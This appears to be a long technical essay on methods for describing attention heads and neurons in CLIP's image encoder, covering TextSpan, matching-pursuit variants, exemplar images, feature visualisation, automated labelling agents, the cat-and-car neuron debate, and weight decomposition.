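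The advantage over random vectors is evidence that the pool of descriptive sentences as a whole lines up with the directions in which heads vary, but it doesn't show which sentence belongs to which head. CLIP's training makes text vectors vary in ways that match differences between images, so real sentences might beat random vectors even if every head received another head's list. One could test this by projecting each head onto the first five or ten texts chosen for a different head. If accuracy fell well below the level reached with the head's own texts, the lists would at least be specific to their heads.

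Some evidence supports individual names. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, Gandelsman and colleagues found that the L22H13 text with the largest coefficient was "Photo taken in Paris, France". They then calculated how much each image token contributed along that text's direction, and the tokens on the tower contributed most. A random vector paired with a random sentence would be very unlikely to pass this test. However, they show only a few such examples and don't measure how often this works.

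### What the pool contains

A head can only receive descriptions that are in the pool. Gandelsman and colleagues built their pool by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general image descriptions with one characteristic each. The prompt included sample phrases, and at least two of these, "Wildlife in their natural habitat" and "An image with cold green tones", were among the top five descriptions for some head. After seeing the first results, they asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds they had found, such as sentences about other colours and letters.

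These additions affect how coherent a list looks. The top five texts for L22H8 are "A photo with the letter V" and the same sentence with F, D, T and X. The head could get this list only because the pool has many sentences about letters. Suppose another head responds to pictures taken through a wire fence, and the pool has one sentence about fences. That sentence might come first, but the next four would have to be about other things. The fence head would then seem to lack a clear role, even if it were as specialised as the letter head.

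If the pool had no sentence about fences, TextSpan would still return a full list, because it can't reject every candidate. The top text might be "Image with houndstooth patterns", since both have repeated lines. The top text can also be garbled, as with "Intrica wood carvingte" for L20H3.

#### Adding demographic descriptions

To look for heads that carry demographic information, Yasser and colleagues added 42 occupations and six demographic entries (male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older) to the original pool of sentences, which numbered 3,497 by their count. They then ran TextSpan on photographs from FACET, a benchmark that labels people by occupation, gender and age, and examined the top 20 texts for each head. The top texts for L23H4, a head in the last layer, included "A photo of a woman" and "Gender male".

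"Gender male" appears to be one of the new entries, so the original pool could not have produced it. "A photo of a woman" was already in that pool and is the top text for L21H2 in the original results. The original pool could therefore reveal a link with gender, though the larger pool made it more explicit. Yasser and colleagues also used different images than the original experiment did, so we can't attribute L23H4's description to the new pool alone.

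They argue that a head encodes demographic information "by construction" if a gender entry explains its variance better than the occupations and visual descriptions do. But that result depends on which other descriptions are in the pool. A head that responded to beards or long hair might get a gender label simply because the pool had no good sentence for either. The new entries also differ in form from the old ones, because each is an average over several phrasings, such as "Woman", "She" and "Feminine face", and over 80 sentence templates. An average of unit vectors is shorter than the originals unless it is rescaled, and TextSpan's criterion favours longer vectors. They also tested what happens without L23H4's contribution, so their case for that head doesn't rest on the label alone.

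*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) uses another method to locate heads linked to gender and occupation, and compares them with TextSpan's lists. The texts for the gender heads mostly refer to gender or to people, which is encouraging. The texts for the occupation heads include "bioreactor" and "dance pose", which the paper interprets as objects and scenes from working life. That interpretation is reasonable if one already knows that these heads help to classify occupations, but few people would guess their role from a text like "bioreactor".

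### When a suitable text is available

Even a good pool can give a poor description, partly because variance doesn't capture what a head does identically for every image. All the FACET photographs show people, for example. If a head adds the same long "person" vector to each of them, its inner products with "A photo of a person" are all equal, their variance is zero, and the text never appears in the list. On ImageNet, where many pictures have no people, the same text could come first. Similarly, a head that responds to X-ray images can't get an X-ray description from a dataset that contains none. A TextSpan list describes a head on a particular collection of images, and another collection may give a different list.

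From the second round on, the text on the list also doesn't match the direction the algorithm uses. Suppose the first text is "red" = (1, 0), and the pool also contains "sunset" = (0.8, 0.6). Step 4 turns "sunset" into (0, 0.6), which is whatever a sunset has apart from redness, perhaps a horizon. A head that varies with redness and with horizons could therefore get the list "red, sunset" without responding to sunsets in particular.

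For example, the top five texts for L21H2 describe a woman, a man, lively children, dogs and a baby, in that order. The first two, "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", share most of their content because both describe a photograph of one adult. Removing the first takes that content out of the second, so the second direction probably has more to do with the difference between men and women. By the fourth round, the algorithm is using what remains of the dog sentence after removing three sentences about people, and it is hard to say what that remainder represents.

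The remaining part of a text's vector is also shorter than the original, and the algorithm favours longer vectors. This gives sentences on new topics an advantage over those that refine earlier ones, which can make the list for a focused head look more scattered than the head is.

#### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the joint space, so even a perfect caption's vector lies some distance from its picture's vector. Training doesn't close this gap, because the loss depends only on how similarities compare. If every text vector contains the same extra component g, and the image vectors do not differ along g, then g shifts every similarity in the batch by the same amount and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

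For TextSpan, g can be a nuisance. Write a text vector as t = g + s, where s is the part specific to that text. The inner product with a head's output is then

⟨c, t⟩ = ⟨c, g⟩ + ⟨c, s⟩

The output of one head can vary along g even if the complete image vectors don't, as long as other components cancel the variation. Every text in the pool then picks up some variance unrelated to its meaning, and the first choice may depend partly on this. Removing the first text takes away much of g, so the effect should be greatest at the top of the list, which is also the part people read. Subtracting the pool's average vector from every text beforehand would mostly fix this, but the printed algorithm doesn't do so.

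### Heads with mixed lists

Many of the 64 lists have no obvious theme. The list for L21H4 includes dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. The list for L22H9 includes food, soap bubbles, a music performance, hands in an embrace and futuristic technology. Some lists contain phrases too vague to check against a picture, such as "Vibrant vitality" and "Captivating scenes" for L22H5.

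Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The head may not correspond to any coherent property. The pool may lack a description of the head's property. Or the head may work with others, so that a role is visible only in their combined output.

The last two explanations can be tested. If the pool lacks the right sentences, adding them should produce a more focused list. If several heads work together, adding up their outputs before running TextSpan should help. This idea has some support from other encoders, since Balasubramanian and colleagues found that components of Swin and MaxViT encode properties better in combination than individually. If neither approach works, it is more likely that the head has no coherent property, but this is difficult to establish because the 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, before counting larger groups, and there is no limit to the sentences one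 could add.

A mixed list could also come from a head that carries two or three clear but unrelated properties. TextSpan would interleave the properties because it ranks texts by variance and doesn't group them. Describing the head's singular vectors separately is one way to look for this. A mixed list doesn't prove that a head does many things, because a single coherent property could also produce one through the effects of length, removal and pool composition.

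### Head Pursuit

TextSpan resembles matching pursuit, an older signal-processing technique that approximates a signal with a few vectors picked one at a time from a fixed dictionary. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) relates TextSpan to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), a version that handles many signals together. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies SOMP to the attention heads of models that generate text, including Mistral-7B, a language model, and LLaVA, which writes text about images.

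Their dictionary is the model's unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model can output. A head that writes along the vector for "December" pushes the model towards saying "December", so there is no equivalent of CLIP's gap between images and texts. In each round, SOMP picks the token j with the largest value of

Σ |⟨d_j, r_k⟩|, summed over the examples k

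where d_j is the token's vector and r_k is the part of the head's output on example k that the tokens chosen so far do not explain. It then refits the coefficients of all the chosen tokens together and recalculates r_k.

After refitting, r_k is at right angles to every chosen vector. Step 4 of TextSpan has the same result, so the two methods differ mainly in how they score candidates. TextSpan uses variance, which ignores anything constant, while SOMP adds up absolute values, so a token that the head writes on every example can come first. SOMP is also sensitive to length. In the example with the shortened "red", the totals are 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for "red" and 4 for "square", so SOMP would also pick "square" unless the dictionary vectors were first scaled to equal length.

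On trivia questions, the method produced very clear word lists for some heads in Mistral-7B. One head had "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and another had "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". A third had "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", and Basile and colleagues labelled it "Politics". The label is plausible, but "recent news" would cover four of the five words.

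The method can also find the heads that specialise in a given concept. One restricts the dictionary to a list of words for the concept and runs SOMP on every head, typically for 50 rounds. The heads for which the words explain the largest share of variance count as the most specialised. This measure avoids the weakness in TextSpan's reconstruction test. TextSpan first projects its texts onto the head's span, so any 60 of them nearly fill it. Basile and colleagues leave the word vectors in the model's full space, where 50 of them explain a large share of a head's variance only if they point in directions along which the head's output varies.

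They then tested the selected heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. Reversing eight or more heads selected for country names, about 0.8% of the total, made Mistral noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country and reduced its performance on other questions less. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads selected by a simpler method, the average score a head gives to country words, reduced performance equally on both kinds of question. In LLaVA, reversing 16 heads selected for colour removed nearly all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. The names given to the heads therefore predicted well what would change, which TextSpan's reconstruction test cannot show.

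The results still depend on the word list, and Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy list can lead to selecting heads for the wrong concept. An incomplete list was enough in one of their experiments, where they selected heads using some toxic words and other toxic words, held back from the list, also became less frequent. These experiments concern the part of the model that generates text. Applying the method to CLIP's image encoder would require replacing the unembedding matrix with a pool of text vectors, which would bring back the gap between images and texts.

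## Describing a component with images

A text description can only use the sentences in the pool, a limit that images avoid. One runs a dataset through the encoder, scores every image for the component, and looks at the highest-scoring images, called exemplars. If a head responds to pictures taken through a wire fence, its exemplars can show fences even if no sentence in the pool mentions them. Someone still has to decide what the exemplars have in common, and several answers usually fit.

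### Ways of choosing the images

For a neuron, one shows the few images with the highest activations. When the activation comes from a patch, one can also mark that patch to narrow down what in the image activated the neuron.

Ranking images by a head's contribution requires a direction to measure it along. Gandelsman and colleagues use the first text that TextSpan found for the head. They rank images by the inner product ⟨c, t⟩ between the head's contribution c and the text vector t, and show the top four. The images generally fit the text.

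They also use a procedure that involves no text. Starting from a query image I, they compute

⟨c(I), c(I′)⟩

for every other image I′, where both vectors are contributions of the same head, and retrieve the images with the largest values. For one query image, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned pictures with two objects. The description pool cannot bias this result, although the viewer still has to work out why the images belong together.

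An inner product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. If the head's output for the query is (2, 1), an image with the same output scores 5, while an image with the output (6, 0) scores 12 and ranks higher. Dividing by the lengths, as cosine similarity does, would put the identical image first, but it would also give full weight to images for which the head's output is close to zero.

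The head's average output can distort the ranking too. Write each output as the average μ plus a deviation d. The score becomes

⟨μ + d, μ + d′⟩ = ‖μ‖² + ⟨μ, d⟩ + ⟨μ, d′⟩ + ⟨d, d′⟩

The first two terms are the same for every candidate image. The third depends on the candidate but not on the query, so it raises the same images in the ranking for every query. Subtracting μ from the query's output alone removes this effect. If a head returns nearly the same neighbours for very different queries, the third term is the first thing to check.

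#### Heatmaps for one head and one direction

A head's contribution is a sum over tokens, so one can trace it to parts of a picture. For each patch i, one computes ⟨c(i,l,h), t⟩ and draws the 256 values as a 16 by 16 heatmap. These values and the class token's term add up to the head's score for the text t. For a given head and picture, Gandelsman and colleagues draw two maps, one for the text on the head's list with the largest coefficient and one for the text with the most negative coefficient. For a direction labelled "isosceles triangle", the regions containing triangles contributed most.

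This is more informative than a map of attention weights, because it includes what the head passes on. A test by Gandelsman and colleagues gives some support for that. They summed the token contributions over all heads, used the object's name as the text, and applied a threshold to turn the resulting map into an outline. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, the average overlap was 54.5%, compared with 43.8% for raw attention and 47.5% for the best of the six earlier methods they tried. But the test covered only the sum of all heads on object names, so it doesn't show that one head's map for "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" is equally accurate. There is also no obvious correct outline to compare that map with.

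As with any map of a late layer, the bright region can be where the head collected the information rather than where the object is. Plotting software also often stretches each map to its own range, so a head that contributes 0.01 looks as active as one that contributes 3. Printing the total under each map solves this scaling problem.

### Why images chosen by a text cannot confirm it

Gandelsman and colleagues describe their top images as a qualitative check that the text corresponds to a property of the image. They used the text to select these images, which almost guarantees some agreement between the two, so the check is limited.

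Suppose a head's output varies only with how red a picture is, and the text vector for "sunset" is (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate represents redness and the second represents a horizon. The head never writes along the second coordinate, so its score for "sunset" is 0.8 times its score for "red", and ranking pictures by either score gives the same order. In a collection of holiday photographs, the reddest pictures may be sunsets, and a viewer would conclude that "sunset" is the right label, although the same pictures would support the label "red" equally well.

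We should also expect agreement because the head's contribution is part of the image vector, so pictures with a high score for a text are often pictures that CLIP as a whole matches with that text. Other heads might return similar pictures for the same text, in which case we would learn little about this head from them.

The check has some value because it can fail. If the top images for "Photo with the letter V" showed no letters, something would be wrong with the label. But confirming a label requires images that the text did not select. One could hide the text and ask people to describe the images, after mixing in other heads' top images for the same sentence. It would be better to take photographs that people have labelled as sunsets, other red scenes and grey seascapes with a clear horizon, and see which group the head scores highest, because the ranking would not build in the result.

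### Choices that change the picture

Any grid of exemplars reflects several decisions, and papers don't always report them.

The first choice is the dataset, which can skew the description. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so a component that responds to fur will probably have dogs among its exemplars, and a viewer may call it a dog detector. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed a similar error with a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. A single neuron's top sentences from one text collection suggested a clear meaning, and its top sentences from another suggested a different one. Ranking images from two unrelated sources is an easy way to catch this error.

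When a component has a value for each patch, the way those values are combined into a score affects which images rank highest. Taking the maximum finds images that contain one small trigger, such as a wheel in the corner of a street scene. Taking the average favours images in which the trigger covers a large area, such as textures and backgrounds. The same neuron can therefore look like an object detector when images are ranked by the maximum and a surface detector when they are ranked by the average.

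Viewers who see only the top images may assume that weaker activations mean the same thing in smaller amounts. Nine exemplars from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images are 0.018% of the collection. Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect, so omitting the rest is a serious problem. The remedy is to divide the range of scores into intervals and draw a few images at random from each. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives examples of weak activations in language models. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to text about MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These weak activations are understandably related to the strong ones, but nobody could have guessed them from the strong ones alone.

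A head's lowest-scoring images can be as informative as its highest-scoring ones, because a head can write just as strongly away from a text as towards it. TextSpan's variance criterion doesn't distinguish between the two directions. Suppose a head's score for "red" is 0.5 on most pictures and −6 on a few pictures of snow. The few negative scores produce nearly all the variance, so "red" may come first on the head's list, yet the top images will be an almost random selection of ordinary photographs. Only the lowest-scoring images would show that the head separates snow from everything else. For a neuron, the negative end can often be left out safely, because GELU, the nonlinear function in most vision transformers, never falls below about −0.17, while positive activations have no upper limit.

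Finally, a small set of images can share an attribute by chance. If 30% of the dataset has an attribute, four randomly drawn images will all have it with a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But a viewer might notice any of a hundred such attributes, and on average 0.8 of them will be common to all four images. With ten images, the average drops to 0.0006.

If two attributes nearly always occur together in the dataset, looking at twenty top-ranked images instead of ten won't make it clearer which attribute the component responds to. One has to add images that would never come up in the ranking.

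### Separating place, colour and season

Suppose the top ten images for a head along some direction all show Kyoto temples among red autumn maples. The head might respond to the place, the colour, the season or some combination. Tourists photograph Kyoto's temples heavily in November, so further top images from the dataset will show the same mixture.

Three yes-or-no attributes give eight combinations, and one can look for photographs of each. The scores below are invented.

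| Picture | Kyoto | Red | Autumn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple with red maples | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Temple with yellow ginkgo trees | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Red shrine gates in summer | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Temple with green leaves in summer | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Red maples in Vermont | no | yes | yes | 8 |
| Yellow aspens in Colorado | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Fire engine in summer | no | yes | no | 3 |
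| Green field in summer | no | no | no | 0 |

Kyoto makes little difference, since changing only the place changes the score by at most 1. Red raises the score by 3 in summer and by 7 or 8 in autumn, so red and autumn together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who tested only the three pictures with a single attribute would have seen scores of 1, 3 and 1 and concluded that the head responds to red, missing its much stronger response to red and autumn together.

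"Red in autumn" is still a strange description, and a ninth picture could improve it. Some garden maples have red leaves all summer. If a June photograph of one scores 8, the season doesn't matter and "red foliage" is the better label. If it scores 3, something else about autumn scenes affects the score, perhaps the low sunlight.

Heatmaps only partly resolve this ambiguity. A heatmap that is bright on the leaves and dark on the temple would be evidence that the component doesn't respond to the place, but it wouldn't show whether the component responds to colour or season, since the leaves show both.

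Each row would need several photographs, because a photograph of a fire engine also shows a street, a driver and some lettering. Editing one picture, for example by recolouring the leaves, makes a better comparison because it keeps everything else fixed. The edit should look natural, because an encoder may respond to traces of a bad one.

### Synthetic images

Instead of searching a dataset, one can generate an image that activates the component strongly. This is feature visualisation. One starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this a few hundred times. In symbols, one looks for the image x that maximises

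a(x) − λR(x)

where a is the activation, R penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without some constraint, the result is usually a fine-grained pattern that excites the neuron and looks like static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, shifted, rotated and rescaled the image a little between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes could accumulate. For a head, one can maximise ⟨c(x), t⟩ in place of a neuron's activation.

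Optimising an image has the advantage of avoiding the correlations in a dataset. A photograph of a red maple in Kyoto includes a temple whether or not the component uses it, while an optimised image should contain only what raises the component's score. However, the absence of a temple from the optimised image would be only weak evidence that the component ignores temples, because the optimisation may have reached a high score more easily without one.

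Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested how much these images help people, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for the strongest and weakest activations of a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the ordinary photographs. The test was fairly easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range.

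Both results were lower on a harder test. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered part of a photograph in one of two places and asked which version would activate the unit more. Participants scored 67% with synthetic images and about the same with dataset images, compared with 60% for participants who saw no reference images. Exemplars of either kind therefore gave people only a slight advantage in predicting which part of a picture matters to the unit, and that is much closer to what a role label describes.

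Later work raised doubts about the synthetic images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the visualisations showed unrelated pictures while the units behaved normally on photographs. This is possible because optimised images differ enough from photographs for a network to process them separately. They also found that unaltered networks process the two kinds of image along rather different paths. Synthetic images can therefore suggest what a unit responds to, but one should check each guess on photographs.

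In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used more than 130,000 human responses on the earlier two-photograph task to compare nine networks, including CLIP encoders. None of the modern networks was easier for people to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

### CLIP's multimodal neurons

The best-known exemplars from CLIP come from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh, Cammarata and colleagues examined the ResNet versions of the model. One neuron in a late layer responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of the comic character Spider-Man. These images share a subject but almost no colours or shapes. The team found similar neurons for particular people, regions and emotions.

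To find the different kinds of image that activate one neuron, researchers ran feature visualisation several times, adding a term that pushed the image towards a face, written text, a logo, a building or another type of content. A single visualisation of a spider neuron might have shown only webs. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) reported that neurons in CLIP's transformer encoders also tend to respond to images that share a concept rather than an appearance.

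For the neuron that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues sampled images at many levels of activation, not just the highest, and sorted them into categories by hand. The strongest activations came almost entirely from pictures of Trump. Weaker activations came from pictures of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. The most negative activations came from pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite* and rainbow flags. "Trump" is a good label for the strongest activations, but it leaves out most of the images that affect the neuron only slightly.

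The spider neuron also shows that labeling a neuron correctly can depend on what the viewer knows. Someone who had never heard of Spider-Man would see spiders' legs, a word and a man in a red costume, and might conclude the neuron mixes unrelated things. Features that respond to written text cause the same difficulty, because their exemplars can look unrelated until the viewer reads the words in them.

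### Systems that put exemplars into words

CLIP's encoders contain too many neurons to examine by hand, so several systems try to describe them without a human viewer. These systems draw their descriptions from different sources. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* presents a version of Network Dissection for a scene classifier. In this version, a segmentation model, rather than human annotators, marks the objects in the images, so a neuron can only receive a label that the segmentation model can assign.

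MILAN generates free text. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected descriptions that people wrote for sets of exemplars, with everything outside the active region masked, and trained a captioning model on them. For a set of exemplars E, the system looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

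The first term favours descriptions that fit the images. The second penalises descriptions that would be likely for any neuron, such as "objects". MILAN uses only the masked top images, so if they all show red maple leaves, its description cannot reflect whether red and green maples score differently.

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng (2022), describes a neuron using its activations over a whole image collection. CLIP scores every image against every word in a list, and the method labels the neuron with the word whose scores best match its activations across the collection. It needs no labelled images or training, and users can add words at any time. It works well on networks other than CLIP, because a separate model supplies the labels. Applied to CLIP itself, it has the same weakness as text-selected exemplars, because the same model produces both the activations and the scores used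 to label them. If CLIP confuses a written word with the object it names, the description will contain the same confusion.

Unlike these systems, MAIA can run the experiment with the maples, at least in outline. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA as a vision-language model with tools for studying a neuron. It can retrieve exemplars, generate pictures from a prompt, edit a picture and measure the neuron's activation on the result. It proposes a description, makes pictures that should and shouldn't activate the neuron, and revises the description if the measurements don't fit. Its descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and often about as well as those of human experimenters. But the paper also reports that MAIA can settle on an early guess and then test mainly pictures that would support it, and therefore recommends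 human supervision. Generated pictures also introduce confounds. For example, a request for "a maple in summer" may change the lighting and viewpoint as well as making the leaves green.

Li, Camuñas and colleagues (2025) address the early guess in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent writes a conclusion, generates new pictures to test it, and starts another round of experiments if the conclusion predicts the scores badly. To check the agent's answers, they built 130 models with known dependencies, such as a detector that responds to an object only in a certain setting. Accuracy improved with the self-checking rounds. They then used the agent to find dependencies in CLIP's image encoder, where the correct answers weren't known in advance. Finding what a recognition model relies on for a given object is somewhat different from finding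 the role of one head.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also automate descriptions, but for language models. They use agents to describe neurons and then evaluate the descriptions in several ways, including by synthesising new inputs. One of their cases is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. Someone looking only at the neuron's top exemplars would very likely miss the response to tornadoes.

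### The cat and car neuron

The most disputed set of exemplars belongs to InceptionV1, a network Google researchers published in 2014 to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. It has no text encoder and no attention heads, so it isn't a vision-language encoder, and findings about it don't automatically apply to CLIP. But the dispute is about how to read a grid of images, and that problem is the same for both networks.

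*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). It called the neuron polysemantic, which means having several unrelated meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) still used it as an example. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons, because those features rarely occur together. If that is right, a neuron's exemplars don't need to have anything in common, and looking for a shared property may be a waste of time.

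Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this interpretation in October 2026. He argues that the neuron responds to V-shaped contours, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car both have. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, he said he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

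The additional images in news reports only partly separate the two readings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes activate the neuron, while rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables to the images that activate it, and a dobermann's face and a snail's shell to those that don't.

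| | V-shaped contour | No V-shaped contour |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car | Pointed cat's face, front of a car: active | A curled-up cat, a car from the side |
| Neither | Fox, flames, pool table: active | Dobermann, snail's shell: not active |

The flames and the pool table count against "cats and cars", because that description predicts no response to them. The dobermann and the snail's shell fit both descriptions, so they don't help to choose between them. The informative images would be those in the top right cell. If a curled-up cat without a V still activates the neuron, then the V shape only partly explains its response. HeadTopics mentions a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. That is compatible with the neuron responding more strongly to a V on a cat than to a V on a pool table. The cat legs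 on the original list also need an explanation. Legs set apart form a V, but it would be useful to test whether legs held together get a weaker response.

An image is also stronger evidence for a description if it tested the description than if it helped to suggest it. A pool table would count for more if Cammarata had predicted from the V-shape that the neuron would respond to it than if it was already among the neuron's exemplars.

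Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the field's big picture. This is a real difficulty because any two objects have some property in common, so a viewer can nearly always find a phrase that covers a set of exemplars. "V-shaped contours" is fairly specific and rules out a lot, but other examples in the essay group together less similar things. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this spread to related inputs "recursive generalization" and traces the idea to a subsection of the 2021 article on CLIP's multimodal neurons.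 It may be a good account of how the neuron came to respond to these things, but whether they share one meaning depends on how "meaning" is defined.

The definition strongly affects the numbers. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range, so a neuron with an unrelated meaning at each end could count as two poles with one job each. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. Hindustan Times compares two results for the same model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Better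 tools and a more generous standard could both contribute to the increase, but these two figures don't show how much each did.

Showing the same viewers exemplars for random directions in the network's layers, as a control, would help settle whether the standard is too loose. If they find a single meaning as often as they do for real neurons, the standard is measuring the viewers' ingenuity. Bau and colleagues ran a control of this kind by randomly rotating a layer. The rotation removed most of their concept detectors, which suggests that neurons in convolutional networks do differ from arbitrary directions. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline for their language-model neurons.

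One could also look at how the neuron computes its response, since this evidence doesn't depend on the words anyone chooses to describe the images. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) groups a neuron's exemplars by which units in earlier layers drove the neuron in each picture. If the V-shape reading is right, cats and cars should activate the cat and car neuron through largely the same detectors of slanted edges. If cats instead activate it through detectors of eyes and fur, and cars through detectors of headlights and windscreens, the shared contour would look more like a coincidence.

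Cammarata presents the essay as informal and as a "working hypothesis". He also writes that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when the network was first studied. After he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He concludes that poor architecture and weak tools had made the original look tangled. This seems to conflict with Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that no modern network they tested was easier to interpret than the original, but the two results use different measures and different networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel counted correct predictions by people who did not know the hypothesis, and running the same test on the retrained network would make the results comparable.

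Researchers had disagreed for years about whether neurons in vision models track properties that people can put into words. *Curve Detectors* used a family of InceptionV1 neurons as a test case, and acknowledged that not every neuron was meaningful. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a direction may have a single, simple meaning that the viewer has no concept for, such as the entropy of a physical system for someone who never studied thermodynamics. Neither side of the cat and car dispute can rule this out by looking at pictures. A grid of exemplars that looks incoherent is therefore poor evidence that a component has no role, in CLIP as much as in InceptionV1.

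## Units smaller than a head

A name such as "Colors" has to describe everything a head writes. In ViT-L/14, a head can write in 64 independent directions. One could pick out red pictures, another blue ones, and several could have nothing to do with colour. CLIP also has few heads compared with the number of things it can tell apart, so *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* suggests that each head carries several concepts. That would explain the mixed lists that TextSpan returns for many heads. Someone who switches off a head to make CLIP ignore backgrounds therefore also loses whatever else that head carries.

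Researchers have looked for smaller units in a head's weights, in the neurons whose output the heads take as input, and in directions that a second network learns from CLIP's activations. Most of these units produce one number per image, so we can rank images by that number without first choosing a direction.

### Splitting a head's weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, propose a method called SITH, which describes a head without running any images through it. It starts from the head's value-output matrix. In ViT-L/14, this matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns but, because of the head's 64-number bottleneck, a rank of only 64. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into 64 simple pieces. For a token z, the head then writes

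Σ σᵢ·⟨uᵢ, z⟩·vᵢ, summed over the 64 pieces

before the attention weight scales the result. Each piece measures how far the token extends along a read direction uᵢ, multiplies that number by a strength σᵢ, and writes the result along a fixed direction vᵢ. Suppose a head has one piece that reads and writes "red" with strength 4, and another that reads and writes "stripes" with strength 1. A patch of red flag with an inner product of 2 along the first read direction adds 8 units of "red". A patch of zebra with an inner product of 3 along the second adds 3 units of "stripes".

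The directions uᵢ and vᵢ are called singular vectors. SITH mostly describes the write directions, since these affect the image vector directly. It passes each one through the final normalisation and projection to place it in the joint space. To reduce the gap between image and text vectors, it then subtracts the average image vector from the result and the average text vector from every concept in the description pool.

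#### Choosing concepts that fit and belong together

SITH's description of a vector is a short list of concepts with positive weights, whose sum should point in nearly the same direction as the vector. An algorithm called COMP, a variant of matching pursuit, builds the list one concept at a time. If r is the residual, the part of the vector still unexplained, each candidate γ gets the score

⟨r, γ⟩ + (λ / |S|)·Σ ⟨γ, γⱼ⟩

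where the sum runs over the set S of concepts already chosen. The first term rewards fit, and the second rewards similarity to the rest of the list. In the first round there is nothing to compare with, so only fit counts. After each choice, COMP refits the weights as SOMP does, but allows none below zero.

Suppose the first choice is "scarlet" and λ is 0.3. "Velvet" has an inner product of 0.30 with the residual but a similarity of only 0.1 to "scarlet", so it scores 0.33. "Crimson" has a smaller inner product, 0.20, but its similarity to "scarlet" is 0.8, so it scores 0.44 and is chosen next. With λ set to zero, the algorithm is plain non-negative matching pursuit and would have chosen "velvet" instead.

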